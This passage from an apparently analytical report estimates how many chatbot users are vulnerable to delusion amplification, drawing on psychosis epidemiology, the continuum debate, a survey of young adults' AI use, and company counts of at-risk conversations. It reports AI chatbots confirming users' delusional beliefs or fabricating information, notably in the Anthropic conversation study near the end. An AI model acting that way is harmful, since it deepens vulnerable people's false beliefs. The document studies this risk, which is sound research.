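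Some of the 79% who reported no psychotic experiences when the study began will have developed mild symptoms between the survey and their illness. Linscott and van Os found that a median of 2.5% of people a year have psychotic experiences for the first time, and according to Cullen and colleagues, about half of patients with a first episode of psychosis remember an early phase of mild symptoms. A survey repeated every few months would probably catch more future patients than a single one.

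The share of future patients found also depends on how many people the questions pick up. With McGrath and colleagues' 5.8% prevalence and the same risk ratio, the share falls to 18%. With Oh and colleagues' 17.5%, from broader questions, it rises to 43%. The Avon cohort's 60% fits the same pattern. At a ratio of 3.5, that share would require about 30% of the children to have reported an experience at 12. A researcher can therefore find a larger share of future patients by asking vaguer questions, but will also include many more people who will stay well.

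### Checking the result against counts of new patients

The table implies 189 new cases per 100,000 people a year, which is far too high: about seven times the rate from direct counts. *International incidence of psychotic disorders, 2002–17*, a meta-analysis by Jongsma and colleagues (2019), found 26.6 per 100,000 a year, with a margin of error from 22.0 to 31.7.

The share of people who become ill during their lives supports the lower rate. At 26.6 per 100,000 a year, about 1.1% of people would develop a psychotic disorder over 40 years, close to Cullen and colleagues' 1%, while at 189 per 100,000 more than 7% would develop one. A high prevalence of psychotic experiences cannot explain the mismatch, because the 0.16% rate among people who reported none is 160 per 100,000, six times Jongsma and colleagues' figure.

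Part of the gap arises because incidence studies mostly count people who have reached a mental health service and received a diagnosis. Cohort researchers often interview everyone, so they also find people unknown to services. Psychiatric News quotes Sullivan and colleagues as saying that 30% of the Avon participants who met criteria for a psychotic disorder had never sought professional help for their experiences. But removing 30% of the 189 cases would still leave 132, so untreated illness on that scale explains only a small part of the gap.

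A "clinical psychotic outcome" is also a broader category than a diagnosis, and its meaning differed between the cohorts. *Self-reported Attenuated Psychotic Symptoms as Forerunners of Severe Mental Disorders* (Werbeloff, Drukker and colleagues, 2012) describes a cohort in which it meant admission to hospital, traced through national records. Cohorts that relied on interviews could count much milder or briefer episodes. This difference can matter a lot. At most 1.99% of the Israeli outpatients entered hospital in up to nine years, whereas Kaymaz and colleagues' rate would give about 5% over nine years for members of the public with psychotic experiences.

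The samples also differ in age. These cohorts often follow teenagers and young adults, and Cullen and colleagues put the peak age of onset for psychotic disorders at 20.5 years. A rate measured at those ages will be too high for a population that includes 50-year-olds.

Follow-up interviews can also produce false cases, and when an illness is rare, even a low error rate can greatly inflate the estimate of how many people develop it. If interviews wrongly labeled one healthy person in 200 as psychotic after a three-year follow-up, they would add about 167 false cases per 100,000 people a year, slightly more than the entire rate that Kaymaz and colleagues found among people without psychotic experiences. It is unknown how much such errors affected the results from the six cohorts.

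Whether the 21% is accurate depends on which of these explanations is right. If the cohort studies counted seven times too many cases in both groups, the ratio of 3.5 and the 21% would not change. Random errors, however, would add the same amount to both rates and make the 21% too low. If 0.13 percentage points of each rate were false, the true rates would be 0.43% and 0.03%, and people with psychotic experiences would account for 53% of new cases. The 21% could also be too high, because someone who says yes to odd questions in the first interview is likely to do so again in the second, which would exaggerate their risk of "becoming" ill. If the true ratio were only 2, the share would fall to 13%.

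It is fairly certain that people with psychotic experiences have several times the usual risk, because the review of adolescents that Staines and colleagues cite found a similar, fourfold difference. The 21% is a rough central figure for surveys that identify about 7% of people. It is less certain that most new cases come from outside this group, since very broad questions or random errors could reverse that result. The evidence is more consistent for strict interview criteria. The Avon researchers' criteria for an at-risk state missed 24 of 28 future cases, and Cullen and colleagues' 10% also suggests that most cases come from outside the group.

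The figure of 189 is unsuitable for predicting numbers of patients. If we keep the ratio of 3.5 but scale the total down to Jongsma and colleagues' 26.6, the yearly risk is about 0.08% for people with psychotic experiences and 0.02% for people without them. These are better guesses at how many will receive a diagnosis. The higher figures, 0.56% and 0.16%, may be closer to how many will have a psychotic episode that an interviewer would regard as clinically important.

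### Why these rates are a background risk

Kaymaz and colleagues published their review more than ten years before ChatGPT was released, and the Avon participants turned 24 between about 2015 and 2017, so none of the people studied can have become ill because of a modern chatbot. The rates measure how often psychosis develops from other causes, including inherited risk, cannabis, trauma and lack of sleep.

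Some people will therefore become psychotic while using a chatbot even if chatbots have no effect. Among a million users with psychotic experiences, there would be 5,600 such cases a year at Kaymaz and colleagues' rate, and about 790 at the rate scaled to Jongsma and colleagues' figure. Many of these people would have chat logs full of delusional ideas, because people who are becoming psychotic talk about what preoccupies them. Only cases beyond this expected number could be due to chatbots. If chatbots doubled the risk, they would add about 790 cases to the lower estimate, far fewer than the gap of 4,800 between the two estimates. Researchers could detect an effect of that size only by comparing users with similar non-users and applying the same definition of illness to both.

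Comparing today's rates with those from before chatbots would be less reliable, because other causes of psychosis change too. For example, Cullen and colleagues report that psychosis caused by drugs has become more common in recent years.

Transition rates also leave out cases where a chatbot amplifies delusional thinking without causing illness. For example, a chatbot could sustain a suspicion that would otherwise have faded, and the person might remain convinced of it for years without ever meeting the criteria for a disorder.

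## Whether mild experiences and illness lie on one continuum

Anyone who uses surveys of psychotic experiences to estimate the harm from chatbots has to assume that people with mild experiences would respond to a chatbot somewhat as people with a psychotic disorder do. The usual justification is the continuum model, but "continuum" can refer to three claims. The first is that symptoms are distributed smoothly in the population, with many people having mild ones, few having severe ones, and no gap in between. The second is that mild and severe symptoms have the same causes. The third is that anything that makes a severe delusion worse would also strengthen a mild one.

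One of these claims can be true without the others. Coughs, for example, range smoothly from slight to severe, but some come from colds and others from lung cancer. Even if two people's suspicions had the same cause, a chatbot's encouragement might convince only one of them. An estimate of harm depends on people responding similarly to such encouragement. Surveys don't test this, because they record what people have experienced, not how people change in response to an influence.

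### The case for a continuum

Jim van Os is a leading supporter of the continuum model. In *Psychosis as a transdiagnostic and extended phenotype in the general population* (2016), he and Reininghaus argue that mild experiences resemble the symptoms of psychotic disorder and sometimes develop into it. The two also share risk factors, including childhood adversity, stressful events, cannabis use, city life and belonging to an ethnic minority. People with either are also more likely to "jump to conclusions", deciding on very little evidence.

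If these factors push people along a continuum, they should become more common with each step towards illness. Butter and colleagues found this pattern for some factors in a survey of 34,653 American adults. Parental neglect, recent cannabis use and unemployment were linked most weakly to experiences that did not distress the person, more strongly to distressing ones and most strongly to a diagnosis. Everyday functioning also worsened in that order. But physical assault and drugs other than cannabis were linked more strongly to distressing experiences than to a diagnosis. The survey's questions came from a measure of personality, and 60% of respondents said yes to at least one, so the mild end of this continuum includes many ordinary people.

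A larger study, *Testing extra-linearity across a psychosis continuum* (Coid, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), used questionnaires from 47,004 first-year students at a Chinese university. The researchers divided the students into five levels by the number and severity of the paranoid and psychotic symptoms they reported for the past year.

| | Level 1 (none) | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 (most severe) |
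|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of students | 13,978 | 23,567 | 6,402 | 2,118 | 939 |
| Close relative with psychosis | 0.5% | 0.7% | 1.1% | 1.3% | 1.7% |
| Physical abuse in childhood | 27.4% | 28.7% | 41.0% | 48.1% | 57.4% |
| Born in a major city | 16.4% | 13.7% | 13.0% | 15.0% | 13.3% |

Family history became more common fairly steadily as symptom level rose, though the highest figure rests on only 16 students. Physical abuse was about equally common at the two lowest levels and much more common above them, and the statistical test confirmed that its link with symptoms was steeper at the severe end. City birth showed no clear trend. After the researchers adjusted for depression, the odds of city birth were about a fifth higher at the top two levels than among students with no symptoms, but the difference at level 5 could be due to chance. Supporters of the continuum often cite city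 life, but these data only weakly support that argument.

### Objections and replies

One criticism is that surveys count people who have nothing resembling a psychotic symptom. David (2010), in *Why we need more debate on whether psychotic symptoms lie on a continuum*, argues that some questions encourage people to say yes. In New Zealand, interviewers told children that some people believe in mind reading, then asked whether anyone had ever read their minds. The Peters Delusions Inventory asks whether people ever feel "as if" others are reading their minds, and a person with no delusion could agree.

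Supporters can reply that even doubtful answers carry some information. In a study that Butter and colleagues cite, people whose reported experiences an interviewer could not confirm had more trauma, more mood and anxiety disorders and poorer functioning than people who reported none. They differed less from people whose experiences the interviewer confirmed. However, this could mean that the questions measure general distress. Most people with psychotic experiences have another current diagnosis, usually a mood or anxiety disorder, according to van Os and Reininghaus. The Chinese data suggest that the questions pick up both distress and vulnerability to psychosis. The odds of having a close relative with psychosis were 3.6 times as high at level 5 as at level 1, and still 2.0 times as high after Coid and colleagues adjusted for depression.

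David also argues that patients' symptoms differ in kind from those of healthy people. He cites a Dutch comparison of 118 patients and 111 healthy people, all of whom heard voices. The voices seemed equally real to both groups, but 30 patients and none of the healthy people attributed them to specific people or things, such as a device in the brain. He adds that critical, intrusive voices never seem to occur in healthy people.

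Loch (2019), in *Schizophrenia, Not a Psychotic Disorder*, disagrees, citing a study that compared patients with psychics who heard voices. The psychics had started hearing voices earlier in life, had more control over them and more often heard something positive, but the voices were otherwise similar. Negative voices were not rare among the psychics, which contradicts David's "never". The Dutch finding about devices and other people is harder to dismiss, but it concerns what people believed about their voices. Those 30 patients had come to explain their voices in ways that were probably delusional. Neither study can show whether a healthy person who hears voices would adopt such an explanation if a chatbot kept suggesting it.

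Some psychiatrists make a similar objection about delusions, that people in quite different states of mind can give the same answer to a questionnaire. A man who feels watched because he has just had a panic attack in a shop isn't having a weaker version of the experience of a man who feels watched because he thinks the universe revolves around him. A questionnaire can't tell these two apart, though a careful interviewer often could. Supporters of the continuum can point to a 1969 study by John Strauss, which David discusses. Strauss looked at patients whose delusions wavered between conviction and doubt, and concluded that delusions form a continuum. His patients show that conviction can rise and fall by degrees within one person, which amplification requires, but not that a healthy person's passing suspicion belongs on the same scale.

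There may also be several continua. *Computerised adaptive testing across the paranoia continuum* treats paranoia, grandiosity and hallucinations as separate traits, each with its own mix of causes, and places persecutory delusions at the severe end of paranoia. On this view, having once heard a voice is weak evidence of whether a chatbot could strengthen a person's suspicions. This is another reason to base estimates on delusional experiences alone. Van Os and Reininghaus would probably object, because they think hallucinations and delusional ideas reinforce each other. *Auditory Verbal Hallucinations in Persons With and Without a Need for Care* finds robust evidence for a continuum of experiences but weaker evidence for a single continuum of risk.

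### The search for a hidden category

The best-known attack on the model is an editorial by Lawrie, Hall and colleagues (2010), *The 'continuum of psychosis': scientifically unproven and clinically impractical*. They complained that nobody had tested whether separate categories, one continuum, several continua or some hybrid best explained how symptoms are distributed.

A smooth range of scores can hide separate groups. For example, men's and women's heights overlap so much that a graph of all adults' heights can have a single hump. Taxometric analysis is a set of methods for finding such a hidden group, or "taxon", when researchers don't know who belongs to it. In *Dimensional psychotic experiences in adolescence*, Taylor, Freeman and Ronald (2016) applied three of these methods to 4,721 British 16-year-olds' questionnaire scores for paranoia, hallucinations and disorganised thinking.

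The simplest method splits the teenagers into low and high groups by paranoia score, using increasingly high cutoffs, and compares the two groups' average hallucination scores at each cutoff. If there is a hidden category, the difference should peak at the cutoff that best separates its members from everyone else; otherwise, there should be no clear peak.

Another method measures how closely two of the scores, such as hallucinations and disorganised thinking, vary together at different levels of paranoia. If there is a hidden category, its members should score high on both and everyone else low on both, so the relationship should be strongest at the levels of paranoia where the two groups mix. The last method combines all the scores into one and checks whether its distribution has two peaks.

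Taylor and colleagues then simulated data with and without a hidden category and measured which set the real results resembled more. Their index runs from 0 (a continuum) to 1 (a hidden category), and values between 0.4 and 0.6 are inconclusive. The three methods gave 0.23, 0.14 and 0.19. When they assumed that a hidden category would contain 7% of teenagers, the values rose to 0.26, 0.32 and 0.41, with the last just inside the inconclusive range. Two earlier taxometric studies, one of college students and one of American adults, also found no hidden category.

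These results are good evidence against a gap in the milder part of the range, but much weaker evidence about illness. If a hidden category were as rare as psychotic disorder, at about 0.4% of people, the sample would contain only about 19 members, probably too few to affect the graphs. Also, most people who will develop a psychotic disorder haven't done so by age 16.

Coid and colleagues used latent class analysis, which sorts people by their pattern of answers. They found no satisfactory grouping in the whole sample or in levels 1 to 4, but they found four groups at level 5, the top 2% of students. Two of these groups, with 51 and 61 students, had the symptoms typical of schizophrenia, and one of the two also had depression. A third was mainly depressed, and the largest had moderate psychotic symptoms and little depression. No clinician interviewed the students, and five groups fit better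 than four on one statistical criterion. The method can also divide a smooth range into groups that differ only in degree. *A Latent Class Analysis of Hallucination-like Experiences in Nonclinical Adults*, for example, found groups in Jammu and Kashmir that differed mainly in severity.

Some evidence against a single continuum comes from researchers who support the idea. *Auditory verbal hallucinations and continuum models of psychosis* describes a systematic review that found continuous symptoms but also a split between people who are liable to schizotypal traits (odd beliefs and perceptions that form part of personality) and people who are not. According to *The Duality of Schizotypy*, Linscott and van Os themselves suggested that the general population contains "two types of people". But according to the same article, taxometric statistics in this field can be interpreted in more than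 one way, and researchers have argued about them with little resolution. If the split is real, many people would have no liability for a chatbot to amplify, and the rest would be liable to different degrees.

### Twin and family evidence

Twin and family studies support the view that mild psychotic experiences and psychotic illness share causes. Taylor and colleagues cite a twin study in which genes accounted for about as much of the variation in severe psychotic experiences as in mild ones, which suggests that the same genes influence both. That study compared teenagers with one another, so it doesn't show that these genes also cause schizophrenia. Family studies provide more direct evidence of a link to illness. A Danish study that van Os and Reininghaus describe found that children with psychotic experiences at 11 or 12 were more likely to have relatives treated for psychotic disorder,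 but no more likely to have relatives with common mental disorders. Teenagers who had relatives with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder also scored higher on most parts of the questionnaire that Taylor and colleagues used, including the part on paranoia.

By 2016, direct studies of DNA had produced no replicated findings to confirm the overlap. Van Os and Reininghaus acknowledge this but note that the studies used a limited early version of the polygenic risk score, which adds up the small effects of many genetic variants. They call for new studies with a more powerful version.

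Even if mild experiences and illness shared all their genetic influences, that would not show that people with either respond to chatbots in the same way, because genes can also affect how strongly people react to events. *Genetic Susceptibility to the Environment Moderates the Impact of Childhood Experiences* reports such an effect for psychotic, depressive and anxiety symptoms. Two people with equally mild experiences could therefore react quite differently to the same chatbot.

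### Three possible curves of harm

Whether psychotic disorder is a separate category doesn't determine how harm from chatbots would depend on vulnerability. David points out that the risk of stroke rises continuously with blood pressure, although a person either has a stroke or doesn't. Psychotic disorder could likewise be a separate category while the risk from chatbots rose smoothly with vulnerability. The risk could also jump at some point even if symptoms lay on a smooth continuum.

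An invented example shows how much the shape of the curve matters. Suppose a million people use the same chatbot equally heavily. In line with the population surveys, 4,000 have a psychotic disorder, 58,000 have had psychotic experiences without being ill, and 938,000 have had neither. Their vulnerability scores are 20, 5 and 1, and the chatbot strengthens delusional thinking in 1% of the people with a disorder. Harm is proportional to vulnerability if the curve is a straight line, and to the square of vulnerability if it is the steep curve. If there is a threshold, only people with a disorder are at risk.

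| Group | Users | Harmed: straight line | Harmed: steep rise | Harmed: threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychotic disorder | 4,000 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Psychotic experiences only | 58,000 | 145 | 36 | 0 |
| Neither | 938,000 | 469 | 23 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 654 | About 100 | 40 |

The harm to people with a disorder is the same in all three cases, but the total harm varies sixteenfold. If the curve is a straight line, 72% of the people harmed have never had a psychotic experience, even though each of them runs a very small risk. If the curve is steep, about three quarters of the people harmed are among the 6.2% of users who have had psychotic experiences or have a disorder. If there is a threshold, people below it could talk to the chatbot indefinitely without harm. The shape of the curve therefore affects how much harm a protection for every user could prevent.

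The total also depends on where any threshold lies. If it were low enough to include everyone with psychotic experiences, and all of them faced the same 1% risk, the total would be 620. People can also cross a threshold temporarily. Ms. A, the medical professional with delusions about her dead brother, might have been safe in an ordinary week but at risk after a night without sleep.

The evidence slightly favours a steep curve. In the Chinese study, the link between physical abuse, which like a chatbot comes from outside the person, and symptoms was steeper at the severe end. But current symptoms are a poor guide to vulnerability. Of the 63 students who reported a schizophrenia diagnosis, 49 were below level 5, perhaps because treatment had helped them. The analysis also used only one questionnaire from each student, so it could not show how students changed after a new stress.

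Van Os and Reininghaus propose a mechanism that would produce a steep rise. In their network model, symptoms set off other symptoms, and adversity strengthens these connections. A small disturbance might cause only worry or low mood, while a large one would spread to psychotic symptoms. An upsetting conversation that has little effect on one person could then have a large effect on someone whose symptoms already reinforce each other. Van Os and Reininghaus describe the evidence for this model as preliminary.

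One cited study suggests that the most severely ill people may not be the most responsive. Participants reported their experiences repeatedly during daily life. The link between feeling that ordinary things had a strange significance and having psychotic experiences at the same moment was stronger in people at clinical high risk than in healthy people or patients with a first episode of psychosis. Antipsychotic medication might explain the weaker link in the patients. If responses to chatbots followed the same pattern, harm would peak among people who are close to illness but not yet ill, so none of the three curves would be right.

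## Surveys of chatbot users: who is exposed and how heavily

Whichever curve is right, the total harm also depends on how many people use chatbots and how heavily vulnerable people use them. Companies publish user counts, but only surveys that also measure psychotic experiences can show how use differs between vulnerable people and everyone else.

### User numbers

OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports that the company had 1.2 billion weekly users in late September 2026. Faisal (2026), in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*, gives about the same figure for ChatGPT in early December, up from more than 900 million in February. Google, which counts monthly users instead, reports in *More than 1 billion people are using the Gemini app every month* (2026) that its chatbot passed a billion in August. Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users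 in a year to pass 1bn*, reports that it had about 650 million a year earlier.

Someone who opens a chatbot once a month counts in every monthly total but in only about one in four weekly totals, so ChatGPT's lead over Gemini is larger than these figures suggest. News reports sometimes omit whether a total is weekly or monthly. For example, Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) reports that Gemini reached "1 billion users", and in July CTV News carried OpenAI's announcement of a billion "active users".

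The ChatGPT and Gemini totals can't be added to get 2.2 billion people, because anyone who uses both would be counted twice. If every Gemini user also used ChatGPT, the two together would reach no more people than ChatGPT alone. Someone with a personal and a work account may also be counted twice within one product. The safest round number for exposed users is therefore ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users, although this leaves out people who use only other chatbots.

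These totals don't show how unevenly people use chatbots. Rijo notes that Alphabet's results don't include figures for daily use of Gemini. Rijo also cites estimates by the research company Comscore that Gemini's share of American prompts to seven AI assistants rose from 17% to 30% between January and June 2026, while ChatGPT's fell from 70% to 50%. But these are shares of prompts, so one person who sends 200 a day counts as much as 200 people who send one each. About one in twelve of ChatGPT's weekly users pays, but this is also a poor measure of heavy use because the figure includes business plans, as Faisal points out.

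### A survey of young American adults

*Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences* (Buck and Maheux, 2026) compared chatbot use among people with high and low scores on a psychosis questionnaire. Buck and Maheux knew of no earlier study that had done so. In July 2025 they surveyed 1,003 Americans aged 18 to 25 through Prolific, a website that recruits paid research participants. They excluded 44 who failed at least one of two attention checks and seven who skipped too much of the psychosis questionnaire, which left 952.

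Buck and Maheux used the Prodromal Questionnaire, Brief Version (PQ-B), which lists 21 possible early signs of psychosis and asks how distressing each one was. They split the sample at a distress score of 20, a provisional cut-off from earlier studies. Of the 952 participants, 267 (28%) scored 20 or more. Most high scorers probably did not meet the criteria for clinical high risk, since only about 1.7% of young people do.

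High scorers were about as likely as other participants to have ever used generative AI (90% versus 88%), but the two groups differed in how often they used it and how they saw it. The table covers the 846 participants who had used it.

| | High scorers (241) | Low scorers (605) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use a chatbot several times a day | 22.0% | 9.9% | 2.56 |
| Last used one on the day of the survey | 42.7% | 30.5% | 1.70 |
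| Start six or more conversations on a day of use | 18.0% | 9.5% | 2.10 |
| Usually spend over 30 minutes per session | 13.3% | 10.4% | 1.32 |
| See an AI system as a companion | 46.9% | 33.4% | 1.76 |
| See one as a friend | 50.6% | 28.9% | 2.52 |
| See one as a therapist | 46.5% | 22.0% | 3.08 |
| See one as a romantic partner | 6.6% | 2.6% | 2.62 |
| See one as a sexual partner | 2.9% | 3.1% | 0.92 |

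An odds ratio compares the odds of something in two groups. Among high scorers, 53 used a chatbot several times a day and 188 did not; among low scorers, 60 did and 544 did not. Dividing 53/188 by 60/544 gives an odds ratio of 2.56, which is larger than the ratio of the two percentages, 2.2. The gap between the two measures grows as the behaviour becomes more common. High scorers had about three times the odds of seeing AI as a therapist but were about twice as likely to see it that way.

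The differences for session length and sexual partners could easily be due to chance. The study's abstract nevertheless lists more than 30 minutes of use per day among the habits more common in high scorers. The question was about time per session, not per day, and the odds ratio of 1.32 has a confidence interval of 0.84 to 2.08. High scorers returned to chatbots more often, but there is little evidence that their sessions were longer. Session length matters because published cases such as Ms. A's often involve very long conversations, and a 30-minute cutoff can't distinguish people who chat for 40 minutes from those who chat all night.

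### Emotional support and company

Among all 846 users, 37.2% saw an AI system as a companion, 35.1% as a friend, 29.0% as a therapist and only 3.8% as a romantic partner. The users were paid volunteers aged 18 to 25, so these rates shouldn't be multiplied by 1.2 billion. Some may also have used the words loosely. A student who revises with ChatGPT every evening might call it a companion without telling it anything personal.

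Buck and Maheux also asked how often people used AI for four purposes. People with higher PQ-B scores tended to use it more for all four, but the correlation was strongest for emotional support (0.33, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one), followed by dating and sexuality (0.23), automating tasks (0.15) and learning (0.14).

One reason could be that a person's PQ-B score depends on how distressed they are. If two people hear the same voice, the one who is more upset by it will score higher. Distressed people also have more reason to seek comfort, from a chatbot or anyone else, whether or not they are close to psychosis. The survey data therefore can't separate people who seek support because they are prone to psychosis from those who seek it because they are unhappy.

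### Delusion-like experiences with AI

For the survey, Buck and Maheux wrote a new questionnaire of 16 statements about AI, based on the most common themes of delusions. Participants rated each statement from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"), and a 4 or 5 counted as endorsement. Between 13.3% and 30.7% of high scorers endorsed each statement. The last column of the table shows how many of the people who endorsed four of the statements came from each group.

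| Statement | High scorers | Low scorers | Endorsers (high + low scorers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovered "hidden or secret truths about the world" through AI | 17.8% | 3.6% | 65 (43 + 22) |
| AI explains secret messages meant only for the person | 24.1% | 6.9% | 100 (58 + 42) |
| AI provides facts about how others are working to harm the person | 17.0% | 3.1% | 60 (41 + 19) |
| AI is at its core an attempt by the powerful to control the world | 30.7% | 14.7% | 163 (74 + 89) |

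High scorers endorsed each of the 16 statements more often than low scorers did, but low scorers were two and a half times as numerous. They made up a third of those who reported finding "hidden or secret truths" and more than half of those who saw AI as an attempt to control the world. Their share of endorsers would be larger in a population with fewer high scorers. If only 10% of users scored above the cut-off and each group's endorsement rates stayed the same, about 65% of those who endorsed the "hidden truths" statement would be low scorers.

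Low scorers who endorse such statements may still be vulnerable, because the PQ-B score depends on distress and grandiose beliefs are often pleasant.

Like the Canadian doctors' suspicions, many endorsements are probably not delusional. For example, 27.0% of high scorers and 10.6% of the rest endorsed the statement that AI systems use their users' data to influence world events, which could be an ordinary political opinion. Some statements describe beliefs about AI, such as that it is secretly watching the person, while others describe uses of AI that could support other beliefs. Only the uses resemble amplification, and endorsing one doesn't show that the belief grew stronger.

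Average ratings were also low, at about 2.3 per statement for high scorers and about 1.6 for the others, so both groups typically disagreed with the statements to some degree.

### How far the results can be trusted

The study was open to anyone on Prolific aged 18 to 25 and living in the United States, so participants were people who noticed it and chose to join. People who earn money from online tasks probably use AI more than others their age, which makes the overall rates unreliable, including the 28% above the cut-off and the 13.4% who used chatbots several times a day. The comparison between high and low scorers is more robust, because most people in both groups would share the habits of online workers. It could still be distorted if the study particularly attracted people who were both troubled and heavy users of AI.

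The two questionnaires also overlap. Both ask about strange or suspicious ideas, and a person who suspects everyone will probably suspect AI too. Some of their 0.40 correlation would therefore exist even if chatbots had no effect on anybody's beliefs. The correlation fell to 0.28 among high scorers and 0.11 among low scorers. Correlations normally shrink somewhat when researchers look at a narrower range of scores, but within the low-scoring group, PQ-B scores were almost unrelated to odd ideas involving AI.

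The new questionnaire is untested outside this survey. Answers to its 16 statements were very consistent with one another, and a statistical analysis suggested that the statements all measure one thing. This could be delusional thinking about AI, but it could also be general distrust or a habit of agreeing with any survey statement.

Careless answers can inflate the rates of rare beliefs, just as interview errors can inflate the rates of rare illnesses. A person who picks ratings at random will choose 4 or 5 about 40% of the time. They would probably also say yes to about half of the PQ-B's items and end up among the high scorers, which would create a false link between the questionnaires. If 5% of the 846 users (42 people) answered at random, they would account for about 17 of the 43 high scorers who reported "hidden or secret truths".

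The attention checks should have removed most careless respondents, and the answers to the question about sexual partners suggest that few remained. Anyone who agreed with everything would have said yes to that question, and only seven high scorers did. People answering at random would say yes about half the time, so seven yeses suggest at most about 14 random responders, who would add only five or six endorsements to any one statement. Carelessness probably inflated the rates somewhat, but it is unlikely to explain the large difference between the groups.

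### Which came first

A single survey can't show whether psychotic experiences lead to heavier chatbot use or the reverse. People who are suspicious of others may prefer to talk to software, but long hours with a chatbot could also encourage odd ideas or cut into sleep. Another factor, such as loneliness or unemployment, could cause both, and the main comparisons don't adjust for such differences. Buck and Maheux accept that their data can't settle the question, and they leave open whether chatbots on balance help or harm people at risk.

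Buck and Maheux cite studies in which people at elevated risk of psychosis were more likely to use the internet compulsively, which suggests that heavy use by vulnerable people isn't peculiar to chatbots. Loneliness was one of the drivers of compulsive use. Studies of the whole range of media use had more mixed results. Buck and Maheux also cite Folk and Dunn (2025), who found that turning to AI for companionship predicted greater loneliness four months later. Loneliness may leave a person with nobody to question an odd belief, so this finding points to a possible route to harm, but it is not evidence about delusions.

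To separate these explanations, researchers would need to ask the same people repeatedly about their chatbot use and how firmly they hold particular beliefs. If heavy use in March predicted firmer beliefs in June among people whose beliefs were equally firm in March, that would suggest that chatbots strengthen beliefs. Usage records would also help, because people are poor at remembering how often they open an app.

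The survey may also be out of date. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users in July 2025 and has gained roughly 500 million since, so the people who now use chatbots several times a day may be quite different from those who did then.

### Counting people and counting heavy use

The simplest way to estimate the number of susceptible users is to multiply the total number of users by the prevalence of delusional experiences. High and low scorers were equally likely to have tried generative AI, which supports using this method for people who have ever used a chatbot. The method works less well for heavy users, because high scorers made up 28% of those who had ever used generative AI but 47% of those who used it several times a day (53 of 113, with a margin of error from about 38% to 56%).

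The following example applies Buck and Maheux's rates of heavy use to a million users, of whom 1.3% have had a delusional experience, the rate found in McGrath and colleagues' surveys.

| Group | Users | Use a chatbot several times a day |
|---|---|---|
| Have had a delusional experience | 13,000 | 2,860 |
| Have not | 987,000 | 97,700 |
| Share who have had one | 1.3% | 2.8% |

The number of susceptible users is still 13,000, but their share of heavy users is about twice their share of the population. Given the margin of error on the odds ratio, their share of heavy users could be from 2.1% to 3.8%. If harm depends mainly on the amount of use, an estimate that assumes equal use would give susceptible users too little weight.

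The example assumes that people with delusional experiences use chatbots as heavily as the survey's high scorers, which nobody has shown. The high scorers made up more than a quarter of the sample, and most of them were probably only mildly affected. People with firmer delusions might use chatbots more, or might avoid them for fear of surveillance.

Counts of people over a short period also overrepresent frequent users. A weekly total includes everyone who uses ChatGPT daily but misses most people who use it every few weeks. High scorers were 28% of people who had ever used generative AI but 36% of those who had used it on the day of the survey. Their share of weekly users probably lies between the two, so multiplying 1.2 billion weekly users by a general prevalence probably slightly underestimates the number of susceptible people.

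## Counts of observed cases: company data, medical records and acquaintances

Surveys like Buck and Maheux's suggest how many susceptible people use chatbots, but not how many have been harmed. Others have tried to count people who already show signs of trouble. OpenAI and Anthropic searched conversations, hospital researchers searched patients' notes, and a blogger asked readers about their friends. Their rates range from about 1 in 1,300 to 1 in 100,000, largely because they counted different things.

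### OpenAI's weekly estimate

OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that about 0.07% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week, and 0.01% of messages, show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so Platformer calculated that this was 560,000 people a week.

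OpenAI got these figures by writing detailed guides to the signs of distress, asking clinicians to review the guides, and using them to look for those signs in real conversations. The mental health guide covers psychosis, mania and milder signals such as "isolated delusions".

The announcement gives no error rates, though according to a footnote, a system sensitive enough to be useful will also flag some people who are fine. Because psychosis and mania are rare, these false positives could make up most of the total. Suppose that 10 of every 100,000 weekly users are in crisis and the system finds eight of them. If it also wrongly flags 62 of the other 99,990, it will flag 70 people, or 0.07% of users. Only about 11% of those 70 would be in crisis, even though the system correctly cleared 99.94% of the users who were well. The true share could also be higher than 0.07%, because some people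 in crisis write nothing that reveals it.

Even if every flag were correct, the figure would not show that ChatGPT had harmed anyone. About 0.4% of people have a psychotic disorder, which would be 3.2 million of the 800 million users if they use ChatGPT as much as everyone else. If a little over one in six of them wrote about their symptoms in a given week, they would account for all 560,000 flagged users. The closest of the five nested groups is users who discuss delusional ideas with a chatbot, but the estimate also includes people with mania who have no delusions.

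The estimate covers one week, and converting it to a year requires knowing how long people stay in the flagged group. The yearly share would be 0.07% if the same people showed signs every week, and about 3.6% if they were different people each week. Psychotic episodes often last for weeks or months, so the yearly share is probably well below 3.6%, but OpenAI has not published a yearly figure.

The share of messages suggests that the signs make up only a small part of what flagged users write. If 100,000 people each sent 20 messages in a week, 0.01% of the total would be 200 messages, or about three of the 20 sent by each of the 70 flagged users.

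OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) gave no new rate. Applying the earlier rate of 0.07% to the 1.2 billion users of late 2026 would give 840,000 people. But that rate is more than a year old, and OpenAI warned that its estimates "may change materially" as its methods and users change. OpenAI has also changed ChatGPT's behaviour. It reported in October 2025 that an updated model gave 65% fewer unsatisfactory replies in difficult mental health conversations.

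There is no earlier figure for comparison either. According to the Khaleej Times report *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation in early 2025, and did not see how many disturbing conversations were taking place.

### Anthropic's study of conversations

Anthropic's researchers counted conversations instead of people. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analyzed 1.5 million conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small AI model discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model then rated the rest for "reality distortion potential", the potential to leave the user with false beliefs, as none, mild, moderate or severe. A severe rating meant that Claude had confirmed delusional beliefs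 or provided fabricated information. About 1 in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) received this rating.

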